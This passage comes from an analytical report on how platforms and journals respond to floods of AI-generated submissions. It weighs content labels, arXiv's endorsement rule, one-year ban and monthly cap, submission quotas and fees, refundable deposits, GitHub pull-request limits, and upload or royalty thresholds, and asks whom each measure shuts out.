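Labels can also make readers trust unlabelled items more. The best-known evidence concerns warnings about false news, not AI labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, people said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, the figure was 16.1% for those headlines and 36.2% for the false headlines without one.

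With these figures, warnings reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if at least 32% of those headlines carry one. Below that, the extra sharing of unmarked headlines outweighs the drop in sharing of marked ones. The comparison with AI labels is loose, because "AI-generated" is a much weaker warning than "false", and the boost to unmarked items probably depends on how many others carry a warning. Still, a platform that labels only 30% of AI content, as in Indicator's audit, could easily leave viewers more confident about the other 70%.

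The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, since readers could then see that an unmarked headline was unchecked. Provenance metadata could do the same for genuine photographs, but photographers who lacked a suitable camera, or whose metadata a website had removed, would face suspicion.

### The case for labels

Even an unreliable mark can greatly reduce the work of filtering, because many producers of slop make no effort to hide that it is AI-generated. In February 2023, 500 generated stories overwhelmed *Clarkesworld*. If 80% of them had carried a watermark that the magazine's software could read, the software could have set aside 400 without anyone opening them, saving more than 13 hours at two minutes per story. The other 100 would have needed as much work as before, and probably more if their senders had disguised them.

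A mark also gives people filtering content better evidence than a guess based on style, but it can't show how much the AI contributed. The EU exempts standard editing from marking, but someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite their own rough paragraph in better English may get text with the same watermark as one the chatbot wrote from scratch. Magazines that ban all AI assistance could reject both, while a journal that allows help with language would need to ask the author how they used AI.

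Labels let readers and buyers choose for themselves. Some people want to avoid AI music whatever its quality, and a label lets them do so without stopping others from hearing it. In marketplaces, a label can also expose a misleading product picture. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, advises that routine touch-ups don't need a label under the EU rules, but edits that make a product look better than it is probably do. That distinction is useful because buyers lose money if the picture is wrong.

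Disclosure rules also make it easier to hold people responsible, because an editor can withdraw work over an author's false declaration without having to prove that the work is bad. Without such a rule, an editor who discovers AI use may have no grounds to object. The US rule against fake reviews similarly punishes deception and leaves honest reviewers free to use a chatbot. ICML's organisers could punish referees for using AI because those referees had agreed not to. The organisers also had a way to catch them, which most journals with disclosure policies still lack.

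## Do submission caps, bans, fees and vouching work, and whom do they shut out?

Unlike disclosure rules, limits on entry don't depend on honesty, because a platform can count submissions, take a deposit or ask for an introduction without knowing who used AI. An ideal limit would be a heavy burden for someone submitting a hundred poor items and almost no burden for someone submitting one good one. Most limits now in use fall well short of that, and much of the evidence for them comes from the platforms that set them.

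### arXiv's four new rules

arXiv tightened its rules four times in the year to October 2026.

| Start | Rule | What it costs the sender |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A journal or conference must already have accepted any survey article or position paper in computer science | Months of waiting for peer review |
| January 2026 | First-time authors in a subject area need an endorsement from an established author | A favour, once per subject area |
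| May 2026 | Authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper face a one-year ban | A risk that grows with each careless paper |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month, including rejected ones | Nothing for the first two, a wait for the third |

arXiv announced the first rule in *Attention Authors* (2025). Survey articles summarise existing research, which a chatbot can do in minutes. The Decoder reports that such papers used to be rare and good, but that arXiv now considers many of them little more than an "annotated bibliography". The rule saves arXiv's moderators work by relying on journal and conference referees, who are already overloaded.

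The second rule is a form of vouching, in which an established member endorses a newcomer. Until January, an email address at a university or similar institution was enough in most fields. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, called the change an attempt to reduce fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Once newcomers have posted a paper in a subject area, they don't need another endorsement there, so the rule only weakly deters bulk submission. But it makes it harder for someone to open a new account after arXiv bans or limits the old one.

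### What endorsement did to newcomers

Of the four rules, endorsement is the only one whose effect on authors has been measured in any detail. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (Wang, 2026) counted first-time submitters in 143 arXiv subject categories from July 2024 to mid-April 2026. The rule took effect in mathematics on 10 December 2025 and in all other fields on 21 January 2026. Relative to the total number of papers in each category, the number of first-time submitters fell by 13.3%, with estimates from other versions of the model ranging from 10.9% to 17.8%.

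Newcomers sent about a fifth of arXiv's papers, so a 13.3% drop in their submissions would reduce the total by only about 3%. Monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March, according to Times Higher Education, two months after the rule took full effect.

The effect seems to vary a lot between fields.

| Field | Change in newcomers | Average number of co-authors per researcher |
|---|---|---|
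| Quantitative biology | −49% | 14 |
| Economics | −49% | 3 |
| Computer science | −21% | 14 |
| Statistics | −12% | 4 |
| Mathematics | −6% | 2 |
| Physics | −6% | 90 |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | −5% | 9 |

The last four changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Wang argues that the rule does most harm in fields where people have few collaborators, because newcomers there struggle to find someone to vouch for them. The table fits this explanation poorly. Mathematicians have the fewest co-authors, yet their field hardly changed. Quantitative biologists have about as many co-authors as computer scientists, but their field lost more than twice as large a share of its newcomers. Biologists and economists may give up on arXiv more easily because they can post on bioRxiv or SSRN instead.

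Wang also thinks that biologists moved from arXiv to bioRxiv. New submitters to arXiv in quantitative biology fell from 3.3 a day to 1.5, while bioRxiv's daily papers rose from 178 to 202, so a general decline in biology research is unlikely to have caused the fall. But bioRxiv gained about 13 daily papers for each daily newcomer arXiv lost. Most of that growth must have another cause, and we can't tell from it where the missing newcomers went.

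The figures for individual fields are also based on little data. The model adjusts for each calendar month separately, so the estimates outside mathematics only compare the weeks of January before and after the 21st. Economics has only about three categories. For physics, a second method based on daily figures gives a fall of 19% instead of 6%. The overall drop is more credible, since weekly figures for all fields except mathematics stayed low until the data ended in April.

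Wang writes that the burden fell on "legitimate scholars" and not on spammers, but the evidence is a count of newcomers, which could include both. Wang didn't measure the quality of the papers that the missing newcomers would have sent. The rule worked well if most of them were customers of paper mills, but it did real damage if most were students or researchers changing fields.

Some honest people certainly have trouble with endorsement. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says they told arXiv about a disability, asked for an accommodation and got the reply "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side of one dispute, but anyone without colleagues in a field has to ask strangers for an endorsement. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, once told Scientific American that arXiv was "limping along" with an earlier version of the system because it was "better than nothing".

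### How well a one-year ban deters people

arXiv imposes the ban only if it has "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the AI's output, such as invented references or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This high standard protects people who merely write like a chatbot. It also lets through careless authors who delete the obvious traces.

Even patchy enforcement of a one-year arXiv ban could be enough to make active researchers check their references, although the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson told Times Higher Education that selective enforcement might give authors little incentive to check. Suppose checking a paper's references takes an hour, and losing arXiv for a year would harm the author's career as much as losing 200 hours of work. Checking is then worthwhile if an author who skips it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of getting caught. Patchy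 enforcement would do little to deter someone who wants a single paper for a CV and doesn't expect to use arXiv again.

CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. A supervisor can therefore lose access for a year because of one careless student, and so has good reason to read the references. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

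When Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban in May, he said that authors returning from it would have to get every later paper through peer review first. By July, Sigurðsson was describing a milder requirement that would apply only to some authors, depending on their offence, and would usually end after three papers.

arXiv's own account suggests that moderators had not yet had much relief. Sigurðsson said in July that rejection rates had climbed and that the number of papers held back for extra checks had climbed faster. The ban was only two months old, however, and some of the papers were probably held for reasons that it doesn't cover.

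### Two papers a month

Before October, arXiv's volunteer moderators restricted unusually prolific authors case by case. Since 2024, arXiv has also limited each person to three active submissions at a time, according to 闻乐 (2026). The new monthly cap applies to every field. Boboris describes it as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

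Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education. That was 1,360 papers a day, about 1% more than September's 1,345. Growth had averaged nearly 3% a month over the previous two years, so the cap may have slowed it a little, but submissions also vary with the academic calendar, and one month of data isn't enough to tell.

A cap of two papers a month affects only people who would otherwise send more. Suppose 900 people send one paper each in a month and 20 people send ten each, for a total of 1,100. The cap reduces the total to 940. If the number of people sending one paper then grows by a fifth, the total rises to 1,120, which is higher than it was before the cap.

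Total submissions may also be the wrong measure. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Dietterich said that a relatively small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If the cap stops mostly those papers, moderators could have less work even while submissions grow. Figures on rejections, waiting times or hours of moderation would show whether their workload is falling.

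Co-authors can also get around the cap by taking turns to submit, because each paper counts only against the person who submits it. The blogger telescoper expects large collaborations to do this. Five co-authors can submit ten papers a month between them.

Avasthi objects to basing a cap on moderators' reading time, and also argues that the cap mostly misses the people causing the problem, since a paper mill can rotate submitters as easily as a laboratory can. It affects a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone with a conference deadline. Rejected papers count toward the cap, but papers withdrawn before publication don't, so authors have a reason to hold back unusual work.

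Most of these people would lose a few weeks at worst. A laboratory can have a second author submit the third paper on the same day. According to Dietterich, the flood was already delaying honest authors by days or weeks. The cap is hardest on people who work alone, because they have no co-author to submit for them and must wait until the next month if arXiv rejects both their papers. They are also likely to have the most trouble finding an endorser.

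Avasthi also asks why arXiv limits everyone if a few authors cause most of the trouble. A fixed limit is easy to enforce, whereas picking out individuals takes moderators' time and can lead to appeals. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary cap but a less convincing one for a permanent cap, and Avasthi points out that arXiv hasn't said what would lead it to lift the limit.

Instead of a cap, Avasthi wants software to check whether a paper's claims match its data and code, and wants authors who attach them to get priority. This would catch many empty papers, but not the formulaic public health studies, whose data are real. It would also slow down honest researchers who can't share their data or, like some of the NeurIPS authors, didn't keep a record of their work.

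### Why a cap might improve what arrives

A cap can improve the average quality of submissions as well as reduce their number. Lawford (2026) points out in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that a cap makes authors choose among their own papers. Suppose an author has *M* papers, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and submits only the best *K*. The average value of those submissions is 1 − (*K* + 1)/(2(*M* + 1)). With a cap of two, an author with four papers submits work with an average value of 0.70. If AI lets the same author write ten, the average rises to 0.86 and referees have no more to read. Without a cap, the average is 0.5 in both cases and the referees' work grows to two and a half times as much.

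This works only if authors can tell which of their papers are best. Lawford cites evidence that they can, even though they are bad at judging how good those papers are. Authors at one large computer science conference typically thought their papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, though the actual rate was about 25%. But at the machine-learning conference ICML, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than referees' scores did. A paper mill that doesn't care about quality wouldn't know which of its papers are best.

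Journals could instead charge a fee for each submission. Lawford compares the cap with a fee that produces the same total number of papers. The table applies the model to an invented case in which all authors write equally good papers, but half of them find each dollar of the fee twice as burdensome as the other half do.

| | Each author has 4 papers | Each author has 10 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average value with a cap of two | 0.70 | 0.86 |
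| Average value with a fee | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Papers sent by each better-off author with a fee | 2.7 | 4 |
| Papers sent by each poorer author with a fee | 1.3 | 0 |

When authors have four papers each, the fee does slightly better, because someone with three good papers can pay to send all three. When they have ten each, the fee has to be so high that poorer authors send nothing, and weaker papers by richer authors replace their best work. If a paper's value had no upper limit, poorer authors would still occasionally send an outstanding one. Neither method limits the number of authors.

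Lawford lists several journals that now use caps or fees. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced an annual quota in July 2026 after its submissions tripled in a year. *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight first submissions in two years. From January 2027, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will allow three submissions a year and count each one against every listed author. This prevents co-authors from taking turns submitting, but people who work in many teams will use up their allowance quickly and may have to turn down collaborations. *California Management Review* began charging a fee in September 2026 because it judged its caps insufficient.

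### Making senders pay a deposit

In 1992, long before generative AI, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed to limit bulk email by requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle would be fairly hard to solve but easy to check. If it took ten seconds, an ordinary user would barely notice, but one computer could send only 8,640 messages a day, and sending a million in a day would take about 116 computers.

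Requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle before each submission works less well against AI slop. Someone who has spent two minutes generating a story won't mind waiting another ten seconds. Suppose a magazine wanted each submission to cost the sender $10, the value of half an hour of an editor's time. If renting a processor costs 5 cents an hour, the puzzle would have to take 200 processor-hours. An honest writer might have to leave a laptop running for a day or more, and the editor would receive nothing. Criminals can also use hijacked computers, whose owners pay for the electricity.

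Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash later proposed a refundable deposit. A stranger who emails someone puts down a small sum, which the recipient can keep if the message wasted their time. Senders often know better than any filter whether a recipient will welcome a message, and the deposit gives them a financial reason not to send unwelcome ones.

Suppose a magazine takes a $10 deposit with each story and keeps it only if an editor judges the story to be slop. A sale earns the writer $480, as in the earlier *Clarkesworld* example.

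| | Bulk sender | Confident author |
|---|---|---|
| Stories sent | 100 | 1 |
| Deposits paid in advance | $1,000 | $10 |
| Chance of losing each deposit | 95% | 2% |
| Average loss in deposits | $950 | $0.20 |
| Chance of selling each story | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Average earnings from sales | $48 | $4.80 |
| Average result | $902 loss | $4.60 gain |

With a deposit, a bulk sender who misjudges the odds might still try once, but would lose about $950 rather than just an afternoon. The magazine could use that money to pay its submission readers, so the deposit would move much of the screening cost back to the sender.

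A poor author with an equally good story faces the same odds but may not have $10 to spare for several weeks, or a bank card that works abroad. Sending ten stories to different magazines would tie up $100. The risk may also be higher if editors are more likely to mistake writing in a second language for slop. Even with a 10% chance of losing the deposit, the average loss is $1, less than the $4.80 the author can expect to earn, so the deposit would still be worth paying if the author had the money.

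A smaller deposit of $1 helps, because the bulk sender still loses $95 on average to earn $48, while the poor author needs only $1 for each story. However, payment fees might use up much of a deposit that small, and curl's founder rejected an entry fee partly because international payments take work to handle. If the magazine waives the deposit for anyone who says they can't pay, bulk senders will say so too, and someone will have to check. The magazine could instead let everyone send one story a month without a deposit, but this works only if people can't easily open more accounts.

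Deposits are also a poor defence against people with more to gain. A paper mill that sells authorship for hundreds of dollars would treat $10 as a minor expense. A magazine that keeps forfeited deposits also has a financial reason to call honest stories slop. Giving the money to charity would remove that incentive, but then the deposits couldn't pay the people who read submissions.

### Limits on pull requests

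Open-source projects can't easily charge contributors, so they mostly limit who can contribute. In February 2026, GitHub (2026) let projects switch off pull requests or accept them only from existing collaborators. Both options block all slop from outsiders, but they also shut out every newcomer.

In June GitHub added a milder option. A project can limit how many pull requests an outsider has open at once. An outsider who reaches the limit has to close one or get it merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August GitHub also let organisations set one limit for all their projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). According to Schmalbach's *GitHub Is Capping the AI Pull Request Flood*, pull requests from AI coding agents count towards the limit, but GitHub sets no limit across the whole site. If 100 projects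 each set a limit of three, one person can still have 300 pull requests open.

A cap on open pull requests restricts careful contributors for longer than careless ones. Maintainers typically close obvious slop within about six hours, so with a limit of three, someone submitting it can send twelve pull requests a day. A careful contributor whose three good changes wait weeks for review can send nothing more in the meantime. The cap still prevents one person from filling the queue overnight.

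A per-account limit also does little when the number of accounts is growing, which is part of DataFusion's problem. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) presents GitHub's limits as a success, but it appeared one day after GitHub announced the feature, so it is little evidence of how the limits work in general use.

In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people a trusted member has approved. Projects can use one another's lists, so a contributor approved by one project doesn't have to start again at the next. Beginners still have to find a first sponsor. Sponsors who face no penalty for bad recommendations can also approve anyone who asks, so a project might withdraw the right to vouch from those who repeatedly recommend people who submit slop.

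### Caps and lost payments on large platforms

In September 2023, Amazon limited each account to three self-published books a day (Zou and Xu, 2026, *After One-Click Video*). That allows 1,095 books a year, far more than any human author could write, so the limit shuts out almost nobody honest. Reimers and Waldfogel found that book releases tripled, so the limit doesn't seem to stop much either, although releases might have grown even faster without it.

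The US National Institutes of Health set a much tighter cap, limiting each lead researcher to six grant applications a year from September 2025, after some had sent more than 40 in a single round. Six is enough for most researchers. The agency knows who its applicants are, so they can't easily get around the cap by opening a second account.

Other platforms accept uploads but don't pay for some of them. Since 2024, Spotify has paid royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous year. In July 2025, YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't earn advertising money. This should discourage people who upload for the money, but not those who want attention or to sell something else.

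Spotify's 1,000-play threshold makes one kind of streaming fraud harder. A fraudster who buys 5 million fake plays and spreads them over 10,000 AI-generated tracks gets 500 plays per track and earns nothing. To collect royalties, the fraudster has to concentrate the plays on 5,000 tracks or fewer, where they are easier to notice. But an honest beginner with 20 songs at 900 plays each also loses $72, assuming 0.4 cents a play. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, but that figure doesn't show how much spam it missed or how many genuine tracks it removed by mistake.

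Zou and Xu explain why a flood of poor videos can hurt newcomers even on platforms without an entry limit. Many video platforms first show a new video to a small group of users and promote it only if they like it, but users have limited time for these trials. In Zou and Xu's simulation, 5% of new videos are good at the start, and nearly all the videos that reach the widest audience are good until the number of new videos triples. If poor videos raise that number to ten times its original level, only about 12% of the videos that reach the widest audience are good.

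These numbers come from a simplified model with invented settings, though the decline also appeared when Zou and Xu changed the settings. They argue that platforms respond by protecting established accounts that attract advertisers and giving newcomers fewer chances. A cap on uploads could therefore help a talented beginner by leaving more viewers for each new video, and a limit of three a day would hardly affect someone who makes one good video a month. To work, the cap would have to keep out bulk producers who use many accounts.
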